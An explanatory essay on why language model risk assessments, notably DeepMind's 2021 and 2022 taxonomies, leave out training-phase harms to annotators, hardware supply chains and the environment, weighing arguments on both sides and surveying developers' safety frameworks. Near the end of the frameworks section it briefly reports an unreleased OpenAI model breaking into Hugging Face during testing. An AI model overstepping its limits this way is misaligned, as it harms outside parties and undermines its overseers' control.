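# Why risk assessments of language models often exclude training-phase harms: annotator labour, hardware supply chains and energy use

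## What a language model risk assessment covers, and how the exclusion was stated

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Developers, governments and academic researchers write risk assessments that describe the harms a model might cause, how likely and how severe they are, and what would reduce them. Many of these assessments cover what a finished model does once people use it, but leave out the harms of making it. Those harms fall on the workers who label its data, on people along the supply chain of its chips, and on the environment that supplies the energy and water for its training.

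The training phase, in this broad sense, covers everything people do to produce a model before it is used, including gathering data, building hardware and running experiments that fail. In the operating phase, the finished model answers requests. A training-phase harm is one that people or the environment suffer while a model is being made. Some people think a risk assessment should cover only the operating phase, while others think it should cover a model's whole life, from raw materials to disposal. Still others think training-phase harms matter just as much but should be handled through other procedures, such as labour law and environmental accounting.

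*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), contains an influential and unusually open statement of the exclusion. The paper sorts 21 risks into six areas and covers only the risks of operating a model, leaving out harms that arise while developers build it.

### How developers make and run a language model

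In mathematical terms a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words or parts of words. The standard design breaks the probability of a whole sequence into a chain of predictions, each for the next word:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to a word given all the words before it. The factors depend on parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside the model. Training presents the model with batches of text and changes the parameters slightly after each batch to make that text more probable. To produce an answer, software picks a likely next word from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

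Developers and data workers first collect text from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. This can take a great deal of labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised.

Pretraining follows, and uses more computing power than any other stage. The model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People have to mine the materials for those chips, manufacture the chips and house them in data centres, which need electricity, and fresh water for cooling. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge of language but isn't suited to any particular task.

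Fine-tuning, which Bengio and colleagues treat as part of "post-training", needs only moderate computing power but many people. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a smaller set of selected examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. Annotators, whom companies pay to write, label, rank or check data, do this work. Developers now need some of it less because they substitute artificially generated data for part of the human material, and because in mathematics or programming a model can learn from answers that software checks against objective criteria.

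Developers alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the model meets their specification. They then add an interface, filters and other software, and release the result. Each request after release triggers inference, the computation by which a trained model produces an answer. Inference also needs chips, power and cooling, and it needs more of them now that developers let models write out long chains of intermediate steps before replying. It does not need an annotator for every answer, although developers often return to fine-tuning to update a released model. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, labour and computing.

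### Risk, harm and taxonomy

Assessors use "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the European Union's AI Act defines it in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, also lists who or what can be harmed: individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet.

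These definitions don't limit harm to the operating phase. An annotator is an individual, and a river that feeds a cooling system is part of the environment. A harm that has already happened also fits, with a probability of one. NIST names the energy and environmental consequences of heavy computing as a risk that AI shares with other software. An assessor who omits training-phase harms is therefore making a choice about scope. Bengio and colleagues narrowed theirs in 2026 and dropped the environmental impacts that the 2025 edition had covered.

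A taxonomy of risks is an ordered list of kinds of harm that assessors can use as a checklist, but it is not a full assessment. Weidinger and colleagues marked each of their 21 entries as "observed" or "anticipated" and described how it comes about, but gave no numerical probabilities or severities. They noted that tools for measuring such risks existed in only some areas. They aimed to support decisions inside organisations that work on language models, inform public debate, and guide research on reducing the harms.

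Nothing prompts an assessor to estimate a harm that is missing from the checklist, so gaps in the list tend to carry over into work based on it. The results often reach the public in a system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. A reader of the card may then be unable to tell a harm that the developer found to be small from one that nobody examined. Scope statements, which set out what a document covers and leaves out, therefore deserve a closer reading than they usually get.

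### What the 2021 and 2022 scope statements exclude

In 2021 the scope statement took up a few sentences in a short section on limitations. After announcing a focus on operation, Weidinger and colleagues wrote: "Risks of harm that are associated with training are not discussed." They named what this removes:

- the working conditions of data annotators, or "ghost workers", with a citation of Gray and Suri's 2019 work;
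- the ethics of the supply chains behind the hardware, citing Crawford's 2021 work;
- the environmental costs of training, citing papers by Bender, Patterson, Schwartz, Strubell and their respective co-authors.

The environmental costs, they added, would receive only a brief reference later on.

A shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), appeared the next year at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It kept all of these exclusions but presented them differently. It now described the omitted harms as "upstream" of operating a model and referred readers to Gray and Suri, Crawford, and the environmental authors. This is a deferral, in which authors leave out a harm on the understanding that other work examines it. But the cited works are scholarship, and citing them does not oblige anyone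 to examine the annotators, suppliers or power consumption behind a particular model.

Neither scope statement gives a reason for leaving out training. The 2021 section opens by saying that the report is part of a broader research programme and necessarily leaves some questions open, but that could justify any omission. Weidinger and colleagues explained some of their other exclusions. They left out the benefits of language models, and so gave no overall ethical verdict, because weighing benefits against risks would take a separate analysis. They left out models that combine language with vision or robotics because, in their view, these require their own risk assessments. They also excluded harms that depend on capabilities several years off, including superintelligence, and referred readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. They gave no explanation for excluding risks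 peculiar to specific applications. In 2022 they again excluded specific applications, longer-term concerns and multimodal models, but made an exception for general conversational agents, to which they devoted a whole risk area.

The closest thing to a reason appears elsewhere, in the 2021 section on environmental harm. It notes that the energy used to operate models had received less attention than the energy used to train them, and might well turn out to be greater. This could explain a focus on operation when assessing energy use, but it doesn't explain the exclusion of annotator labour.

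The boundary is also less firm than the scope statement suggests. Weidinger and colleagues propose a taxonomy of risks from the "development and use" of language models in their introduction, and their abstract still warns that both training and operating the models can carry high environmental costs. The corresponding taxonomy entry is titled "Environmental harms from operating LMs", but the appendix listing evidence for each risk supports it with works by Strubell, Bender and Patterson with their co-authors, all of which the scope statement cites on the excluded costs of training.

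The 2022 paper also relies on evidence about training when it discusses the environmental harms of operation. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that most of the available evidence on energy concerns training. They cite 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for DeepMind's model Gopher, which matches the emissions of roughly 300 passengers flying from London to New York and back, and an estimated 552 tonnes for OpenAI's GPT-3. They also mention the water that cools data centres and the precious metals used in chips. In practice, both versions cover some of the environmental harms of training.

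In the job quality section of their 2021 paper, Weidinger and colleagues worry that people in low-paid jobs who monitor and validate the outputs of language models will face monotonous tasks, a faster pace and less autonomy. Annotators who rank a model's answers during fine-tuning do very similar work. But the section covers jobs that appear or change once businesses adopt the technology, not the work done earlier to train the model.

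### Training as the cause of a harm and as its place

The authors trace a large part of the taxonomy back to training, which remains central to their account as a cause of harm. They exclude the harm that people or the environment suffer during training itself. The later arguments about scope are hard to follow without this distinction, and GPT-3 illustrates both kinds of harm.

The taxonomy includes stereotyping, even though training causes it, because people are harmed by it in the operating phase. Weidinger and colleagues report a test by Abid and co-authors in which GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%. Language models are trained to reproduce the patterns in their training text, and as they get better at this, they also get better at reproducing its prejudices and may even exaggerate them. The remedies also lie largely in training: choosing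 and documenting the data more carefully, or fine-tuning the model on examples that counteract the stereotype. But the association harms nobody until someone uses the model. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of software that analyses CVs and recommends applicants from some groups less often than others.

Training GPT-3, by contrast, emitted the 552 tonnes of greenhouse gases before any customer used the model. If OpenAI had never released GPT-3 after training it, its biases could not have affected any job applicant, but the emissions would have been the same. Likewise, shelving the model would not undo whatever annotators went through while labelling data.

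A single case can contain harms of both types. Scatterlab's chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Weidinger and colleagues cite it as an example of a model leaking private information, a harm that occurs in use but is caused in training. They also mention that Scatterlab was fined for harvesting user data without consent. The harvesting wronged users before anyone used the chatbot, and would have done so even if the chatbot had never leaked anything.

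Reducing a harm that the taxonomy lists could add to one that it omits. To reduce toxic or biased output, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) recommend measures that include better curation of training data and further fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues point out that both can involve large amounts of human labelling. Somebody may have to read the toxic material in order to label it. Weidinger and colleagues advise anyone working on one risk to consider the others, so as not to aggravate them, and give the example of toxicity filters that work against marginalised groups. A developer who follows this advice using their taxonomy will check for effects on those groups, but will find no entry for the people doing the labelling.

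## The case for assessing only the harms of operation

Weidinger and colleagues left training-phase harms out of their 2021 taxonomy without saying why, so anyone defending the exclusion has to supply the reasons. A defender can argue that a risk assessment is the wrong place to deal with those harms without thinking that annotators or miners matter less than users.

At least six arguments support assessing only the harms of operation. Two, based on decision relevance and product safety practice, are reconstructions of what a careful defender might say. The other four, based on specificity, measurability, competence and the difference between risks and known harms, draw on reasoning that OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published. But both companies were mostly deciding which dangers to track or who should test for them, and neither offered the reasoning as a defence of the 2021 exclusion.

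### Decision relevance

This is probably the best of the six arguments, and it runs as follows:

1. A risk assessment should inform a decision, so it should cover the harms that depend on which option the decision-maker picks.
2. The decision in question is whether to release a finished model.
3. By that point the training-phase harms have already happened, and they are the same whether the developer releases the model or shelves it.
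4. The assessment should therefore leave them out.

Suppose training a model emitted 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and operating it would emit 3,000 tonnes a year. Releasing the model and running it for two years would bring the total to 16,000 tonnes, while shelving it would leave the total at 10,000. The 6,000-tonne difference comes entirely from operation, because both totals include the emissions from training.

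Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new model's dangerous capabilities before first making it available outside the company. An assessor can still change what happens to users at that point, but can't change the work annotators have already done.

The second premise is the weak point, because the same developer had earlier had to decide whether to train the model at all. That choice was between 16,000 tonnes of emissions and none, and training accounted for 10,000 of those tonnes. Emissions from operation would exceed those from training only after three years and four months.

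The gap grows when a firm trains repeatedly. Suppose it trains a new model every year and runs each one for a year before replacing it. After five years it has emitted 65,000 tonnes, of which assessors have counted only 15,000 across the five release assessments. They left out the 50,000 tonnes from training because each run was over by the time they assessed the model. But at the first assessment, the firm could still have cancelled the other four runs.

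A defender can reply that the firm should keep the release assessment as it is and add another before each training run. That is sensible, but the firm would then have a risk assessment that covers training, so the defender has conceded the main point.

Assessing training-phase harms at release could also help annotators. If a regulator announced that it would block any model whose developer had underpaid its annotators, developers would have a motive to pay properly from the start. Blocking a model would not help the people who had already labelled its data, but the threat of a block could protect later annotators. Some remedies for past harm, such as back pay or counselling, are also still possible at release.

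The argument from decision relevance defends a release checklist much better than it defends the 2021 taxonomy. The taxonomy aimed to support decisions by "organisations working on LMs", and in 2022 Weidinger and colleagues wrote of organisations that perform language model research. Neither description is limited to decisions about release. Such organisations also decide whether to train a model, how large to make it and whom to hire for the labelling.

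Developers also treat training as a decision that needs justifying. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which are supposed to explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of "training or deploying" its models.

### Specificity

One argument for assessing only the harms of operation is that a language model risk assessment should cover the dangers that language models in particular create. Many outsourced jobs pay badly, and the mines that supply chip makers also supply the makers of phones and cars. Low pay and mining injuries would therefore belong in a general account of outsourcing or electronics.

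OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which dangerous capabilities to track, contains a similar test. A risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome without frontier AI (the most capable current models), using existing tools such as those available in 2021. The comparison includes the outcome's scale, its cost and the kind of person who could cause it. However, OpenAI uses this test to pick a few priorities and doesn't suggest that every risk assessment should apply it.

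The 2021 taxonomy would itself fail a test that admitted only risks specific to language models. Weidinger and colleagues write that several of their risks are "neither novel nor exclusive to LMs", and the last of their six areas covers risks that apply to AI systems more broadly. The taxonomy also has an entry for the energy used in operation, although electricity does the same damage whether it powers a chatbot or a video service.

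A defender might loosen the test and include a familiar harm if language models give it a new form or a much larger scale. This is closer to the approach of the taxonomy, which describes how each familiar risk shows up in language technologies. But some harms of annotation work pass the looser test too. Content moderators were reading violent and abusive posts long before ChatGPT, but the job of ranking a model's abusive answers so that the next version gives fewer of them exists because of how developers fine-tune these models. A miner's injury probably still fails, because the work is much the same whether the metal ends up in a phone or a data centre. Specificity would therefore exclude some training-phase harms but not others, and some harms of operation as well, so it gives no reason to draw the line where operation begins.

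### Measurability

An evaluator can give a model the same thousand prompts today and next month, count the toxic answers, and publish the method for others to repeat. Evaluators cannot run such a test on a mine or on a labelling office on another continent. If an assessment should include only what they can test in this way, it should exclude labour and supply chains.

OpenAI has a similar requirement. For each capability it tracks, the company must be able to build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. In a later Google DeepMind paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) observe that evaluators cover only some possible harms and choose them partly according to what is tractable. They present this as a limitation because it leaves some aspects of safety unexamined.

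The best objection comes from the same paper, which suggests surveys and interviews to assess harm to annotators who see harmful model outputs, and detailed local studies to find out how a data centre affects nearby water sources. Electricity use can be metered, which gives a firmer number than most tests of a model's behaviour.

Harms of operation can also be very hard to measure. Weidinger and colleagues mention the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it. They also reviewed the safety evaluations of generative AI known to them by October 2023. They found 83 on representation harms such as stereotyping, but 17% of these dealt with binary gender and occupation, while traits such as age, religion and disability got little attention. Across all kinds of harm, they found four evaluations of audio output and none of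 video. They called for people to develop the missing evaluations and did not propose dropping the poorly covered risks from the list.

The defender's best reply is that assessors may be unable to get the information they need. A developer may not know which mine its chip maker's suppliers buy from, and nobody can interview workers they can't locate. This is a serious obstacle for hardware, where an honest assessor might be able to write little more than that nobody has looked. The reply is much weaker for the electricity used in training, which the developer or its cloud provider can meter. It is also weak for annotators, because some contractor has them on its payroll. Even for hardware, the difficulty of measurement seems a better reason to report wide uncertainty than to leave the subject out.

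### Competence

The people who evaluate models tend to know about software and statistics. They don't know how to tell whether a labelling contractor is breaking local wage law, and if they tried, they might reassure readers without evidence, which would be worse than saying nothing. So they should assess the model and leave working conditions to labour inspectors.

Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 evaluation framework partly supports this case. It has three layers, and they argue that different organisations will be better placed to work at different layers because of their expertise, infrastructure or established practices. Model developers have the main responsibility for capability evaluation, which tests the AI system and its technical parts. Companies that build applications are best placed for human interaction evaluation, which studies effects on the people who deal with the system.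 Governments and other outside parties are often best placed for systemic impact evaluation, which looks at society, the economy and the natural environment. Harm to annotators comes under human interaction evaluation and damage from data centres under systemic impact evaluation, so a model developer could argue that neither is mainly its job.

But the framework divides the work of a single safety evaluation, and it calls for the results from all three layers to be combined. It adds that, more often than not, every party has some responsibility at every layer. The developer's responsibility rests on knowing what it is building and being free to choose how. Both apply to annotation, since the developer writes the labelling instructions and chooses the contractor. The 2023 taxonomy of harm, which shares some authors with the 2021 paper that left annotators out, uses underpaid annotation as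 its example of socioeconomic and environmental harm.

Developers already assess other risks for which they lack in-house expertise. Few software engineers can judge whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen. OpenAI consults independent experts when it assesses such risks, and Anthropic allows specialists in different fields to split the outside review of a Risk Report. A developer could bring in a labour specialist in the same way.

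The defender can answer that the cases differ, because a company that investigates its own contractors has a motive to find nothing, while a labour inspector has legal powers and no stake in the result. People who want separate procedures for training-phase harms rely heavily on this argument. It is a good reason to prefer an outside investigator, but it is irrelevant to whether the risk assessment should report what the investigator found.

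### Risks and known costs

In ordinary speech, a risk is something that might happen. On this argument, the harms of training are certain. A training run always uses electricity, for example, and the developer knows roughly how much. Known harms should therefore be recorded in accounts, while a risk assessment should deal with uncertain events that an organisation can still prepare for.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* comes close to this argument when it says its criteria select capabilities for which it is a priority "to prepare in advance". Weidinger and colleagues likewise call their taxonomy an exercise in foresight.

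Yet most of the harms they foresee had already happened. The 2022 version labels risks "observed" by default and covers observed risks more fully. A defender could point out that a kind of harm that has been observed before is still uncertain in each new case. But this is also true of annotation and energy use. Before a project starts, its managers can't know how many annotators will suffer lasting distress, or how many failed experiments will add to the electricity bill.

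The usual definition of risk also counts against the argument. In its simplest form it is a product:

expected harm = probability × severity

If a harm has a severity of 50 on an arbitrary scale and a probability of 0.2, its expected harm is 10. As evidence raises the probability towards 1, the expected harm rises towards 50. A rule that excludes harms that are certain to occur would therefore remove this one when its expected harm is greatest.

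The argument still supports handling the two kinds of harm differently, because a known harm needs a budget and a remedy, while an uncertain event needs monitoring and a plan. This may justify separate chapters, or even separate documents, provided that somebody adds up the harms in both. Anthropic says its policy sets out how it aims to make sure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Training-phase harms are among those costs. In its Risk Reports, however, the company commits only to weighing benefits against catastrophic risks, so a certain but smaller harm can be left out of the comparison.

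### Product safety practice

The last argument, also a reconstruction, is an analogy with drug regulation. A regulator reviewing a new drug asks what it does to patients, not what the factory pays its packers, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the review worse. A language model risk assessment is also a product safety review, so it should cover only what the product does to users and the public. Drug regulators do inspect factories, but for problems such as contamination that would reach the patient. The 2021 taxonomy similarly considers training mainly for its effects on the model's users and the public.

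However, the taxonomy covers far more than a drug review does. Its subject is "ethical and social risks", and its entries include inequality, job quality and damage to creative professions. Drug regulators don't reject a medicine because it might put surgeons out of work. If an assessment covers the jobs of people who never use the product, the drug analogy can't explain why it leaves out the jobs of people who helped to make it.

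Safety practice also varies more than the analogy implies. Weidinger and colleagues base their 2023 framework on system safety, a school of engineering that moved from checking components one at a time to studying the whole arrangement of people and machines. The drug review can leave out wages because other authorities are supposed to check them. The analogy can't establish whether anyone does the same for annotators in a model's supply chain, which is a factual question.

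A defender might narrow the claim by saying that the analogy was only ever meant for actual safety reviews. The obvious candidates are the safety frameworks of the large AI developers.

### How developers' safety frameworks select risks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying and containing its models' most dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, covers twelve such frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They share the use of capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and the developer must take new precautions. The choice of risks in these documents also matters outside the companies because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and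 the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI gives the most explicit criteria. It tracks a capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets all five conditions below. The last column applies these conditions to training-phase harms, which OpenAI does not do.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How training-phase harms fare |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | The paths are easy to identify, but they run through purchasing and hiring, not through anything a model can do |
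| Measurable | Tests of capability that closely track the potential for the harm | Assessors can meter electricity and survey annotators, but testing the model reveals neither |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A single training run falls far short |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI | Low pay, mining injuries and emissions are all much older |
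| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right | Some would pass: a mine collapse is immediate, and carbon dioxide is hard to recover from the air |

The severity bar alone rules out the made-up training run from earlier. If each of its 10,000 tonnes did an illustrative $200 of damage, the total would be $2 million, and it would take 100,000 such runs to reach $200 billion. OpenAI says it set the bar high on purpose and that its other safety work addresses many lesser harms.

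Harm to annotators would not qualify under OpenAI's framework, however severe it was, because the criteria apply to the model's capabilities. The current list consists of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In September OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds to classify a new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026).

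A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to covering training-phase harms. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and its definition of systemic risk includes severe harm from the "development" of advanced models as well as from their use. Its thresholds are also lower, since the definition includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident.

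If a mine supplying metal for AI chips collapsed and killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough, and in a loose sense the deaths would come from developing AI. But it would be a stretch to say that the model contributed to them, and the accident fits none of the four categories OpenAI lists: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Emissions and low pay would be ruled out sooner, because neither does its damage in a single incident.

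Anthropic's policy, in the version of July 2026, covers "catastrophic" risks but sets no figure for them. It defines them as harms on the order of existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must give the criteria it used to choose its threat models. The reports cover the company's "models and actions", which could in principle include how it buys labour and chips, but only if the resulting harm were catastrophic. For other concerns, Anthropic points to its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, which governs how customers may use a model and doesn't protect the people who labelled its data.

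Google DeepMind assesses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research together with misalignment. For each risk, it identifies how a model could lead to severe harm and sets a threshold at the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable for further development and release.

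Two models with the same abilities would therefore get the same verdict, even if well-paid staff labelled the data for one and traumatised contractors labelled it for the other. Google DeepMind (2025) says the framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". In April 2026 it added a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but less than severe. The new tier also depends on what a model can do, so it still excludes training-phase harms.

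As written, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's criteria exclude the harms that the 2021 scope statement set aside, and Anthropic's could cover them only if they became catastrophic. This gives the operation-only view limited support, because the frameworks also leave out most harms of operation. Stereotyping, leaks of personal data and the everyday spread of false information are too mild or too familiar to meet the criteria.

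The companies also address what happens before release. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the framework's highest threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. Constantin reports that the current revision was partly a response to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. This harm occurred during development, and it falls within the framework's concerns because the model's own hacking ability caused it.

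## The case for assessing the whole life of a model

On the whole-life view, a risk assessment should cover everything from mining the materials for a model's hardware and labelling its data, through the model's use, to disposing of the hardware. Much of the reasoning for this view comes from works that Weidinger and colleagues cited in 2021 when they set aside the harms of training.

### Looking at the cost before building

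In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Much of the paper is about what models do in use, such as repeating stereotypes, producing extremist propaganda and leaking personal information. But they begin with the environmental impact of building the models, and think researchers should too.

Bender and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the expense and environmental impact of a line of research before they settle on it, while they can still choose a less expensive or less polluting one. They recommend a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed, works backwards to possible causes and considers other plans. They also cite an estimate by Strubell and co-authors that, with one method of designing translation systems, each extra 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality,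 cost about $150,000 in computing. A team that sees this figure in advance can decide that the gain isn't worth the money and the emissions.

*Atlas of AI* (Crawford, 2021) examines the whole industry. It opens with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Investigators found that Hans was responding to tiny changes in the posture and breathing of his questioners, who didn't know they were giving him cues. They had to study the people around the horse to explain what he could do. Crawford similarly treats AI as something people make out of natural resources, fuel, labour and infrastructure, and the first two chapters are about the earth and work.

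Crawford also argues that every definition of AI shapes how people understand, measure, value and govern it. Analysts who define it as a set of algorithms exclude the harms of computing before anyone has assessed them. Crawford adds that this narrow view suits those who already hold power in technology, finance and government. The point about definitions doesn't depend on that claim, since engineers could use the same narrow definition out of habit.

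### Labour and energy as standard categories

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, turned this kind of criticism into a list of things to evaluate. They invited thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government to two workshops, one to define categories of social impact and one to discuss whether evaluators could assess them. Thirty researchers then spent a year reviewing existing methods. The co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Hugging Face.

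Solaiman and colleagues arrived at seven categories for a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application. Four resemble entries in the DeepMind taxonomy: stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, and privacy. The other three are financial costs, environmental impact, and the labour of data work and content moderation. They recommend giving all seven equal importance.

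Labour and energy appear in this group because evaluators can examine them without knowing how anyone will use the model. This partly reverses the argument for assessing only a model's operation. Nobody can tell how many job applicants a general-purpose model will harm until somebody builds hiring software with it, but whether the developer underpaid its annotators is already settled by the time the model is finished.

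Solaiman and colleagues suggest that developers compare working conditions with published standards such as the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Developers should also record how they instructed, assessed and paid workers. If the work involves traumatic material, the record could include breaks, psychological support and a limit on how much of it an annotator sees in one session. Solaiman and colleagues also list software that estimates the emissions of a training run and mention life-cycle assessment, a standard method that adds up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal. They acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on what belongs in an AI system's total footprint.

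A later review, *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), covers a wider range of harms in less detail. It draws on 167 papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. It sorts the harms into 14 categories and marks whether each affects individuals, society or the biosphere. The biosphere level includes people who suffer from damage to their environment. One activity can do harm at all three levels. Mining metals for chips, for example, can injure a miner, break up a community and ruin the land around it.

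Bias and prejudice appeared in 71 of the papers (42.5%), and environmental harm to the biosphere in 19 (11.4%). The counts show what researchers wrote about up to 2023 but don't measure how much harm anyone suffered. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues use the counts to argue that environmental harm needs more study.

### Upstream harm as somebody else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but tended to think that someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it.

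Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages programmers to treat other people's components as inert goods. One engineer, who had built a translation demonstration from existing components, said his team didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework. He thought the final responsibility lay with the client who would deploy the service.

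Most of the interviews dealt with harm to users and the public, so they are only indirect evidence about annotators and miners, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. A labelled dataset from a contractor, for example, is also a component that a buyer can use without learning anything about the people who labelled it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) similarly concludes from the interviews that people who answer only for the components they control may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

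Widder and Nafus suggest that companies should routinely ask their suppliers whether the crowd workers who labelled the data earned an appropriate wage, as buyers of physical goods often do. Companies would have a reason to ask if their risk assessments included an entry for annotation.

### Full benefits and full costs

Developers usually defend their models by pointing to the good they will do. If an assessment credits a model with all of its benefits, it seems only fair to charge it with all of its costs:

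net value = benefits − harms of operation − harms of training

Suppose that, on some arbitrary scale, a model's benefits come to 100, the harms from its use to 40 and the harms from its training to 70. Its net value is 60 if we leave out the training harms but −10 if we include them, so people would have been better off if nobody had made it.

As in the earlier release-decision example, a developer that has already trained the model should still release it. The argument therefore applies to the decision to train and to any later judgement about whether the model was worth making. It doesn't apply directly to the 2021 taxonomy, because that also left out benefits, but it does apply to anyone who weighs the risks from such a taxonomy against a model's benefits.

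The argument works best for emissions, where both phases share a unit. Bender and colleagues point out that inference may cost far more than training in the long run, so a model that is expensive to train but cheap to run can be the better choice. Suppose one model emits 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide in training and 2 tonnes per million requests, while another emits 900 tonnes in training and 1 tonne per million requests:

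| Requests answered | Model that is cheap to train | Model that is cheap to run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 700 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| 400 million | 1,300 tonnes | 1,300 tonnes |
| 1 billion | 2,500 tonnes | 1,900 tonnes |

An assessor who counts only training will always prefer the first model, even above 400 million requests, where the second is better. Counting only operation leads to the opposite mistake below that number. To choose correctly in both cases, the assessor has to add the two phases together.

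Labour and stereotyping have no such common unit. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues want a broad assessment but are sceptical of weighing harms against benefits. They argue that many harms of foundation models are too hard to trace to weigh precisely, particularly where a small harm accumulates across billions of people. They also think that such calculations distract from questions about who holds power.

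A full total of the harms may be impossible, which is a difficulty for the balance argument. But leaving a harm out of a comparison has the same effect as counting it as zero, which is usually a worse estimate than a wide range. A reasonable compromise is to report the harms of both phases side by side and add up only those that share a unit.

### Who pays and who benefits

A total can also hide who bears the harms and who gets the benefits. Bender and colleagues write that the risks and benefits of language technology "do not accrue to the same people". They ask whether it's fair for residents of the Maldives, which rising seas may largely submerge by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones in their language, Dhivehi. They ask the same about 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan. General-purpose models have since become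 usable in many more languages, which weakens the point about language, but the people most exposed to flooding are still mostly not the people who profit from AI.

The contrast is even sharper in hardware. In *Anatomy of an AI System*, Crawford and Joler (2018) traced the labour, data and natural resources behind a single Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) highlighted their point that a child working in the mines would need 700,000 years of nonstop labour to earn what Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made in a day.

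None of these works measures how often the people harmed in training go without the benefits, and some of those people do benefit. Annotators receive wages, and some may prefer the job to their other options. An assessor should record that benefit, but a wage doesn't cancel out an injury that the employer could have prevented.

Harm is unequally distributed during operation as well as training. An applicant rejected by biased hiring software didn't choose the software and gains nothing from it. Emissions from inference warm the Maldives just as much as emissions from training do. The argument from unequal distribution therefore supports looking in both phases for people who bear harm without benefit. It counts against assessing only operation because annotators and miners are clearly among those people, and they have less chance than customers to complain to the developer or stop using the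 product.

### Lists that look complete

Weidinger and colleagues called their 2022 taxonomy "comprehensive" in its abstract and stated its exclusions later in the paper. Those who favour assessing a model's whole life can object that a scope statement does little to keep later work from repeating the gaps in a checklist, because people who remember the list forget its limits.

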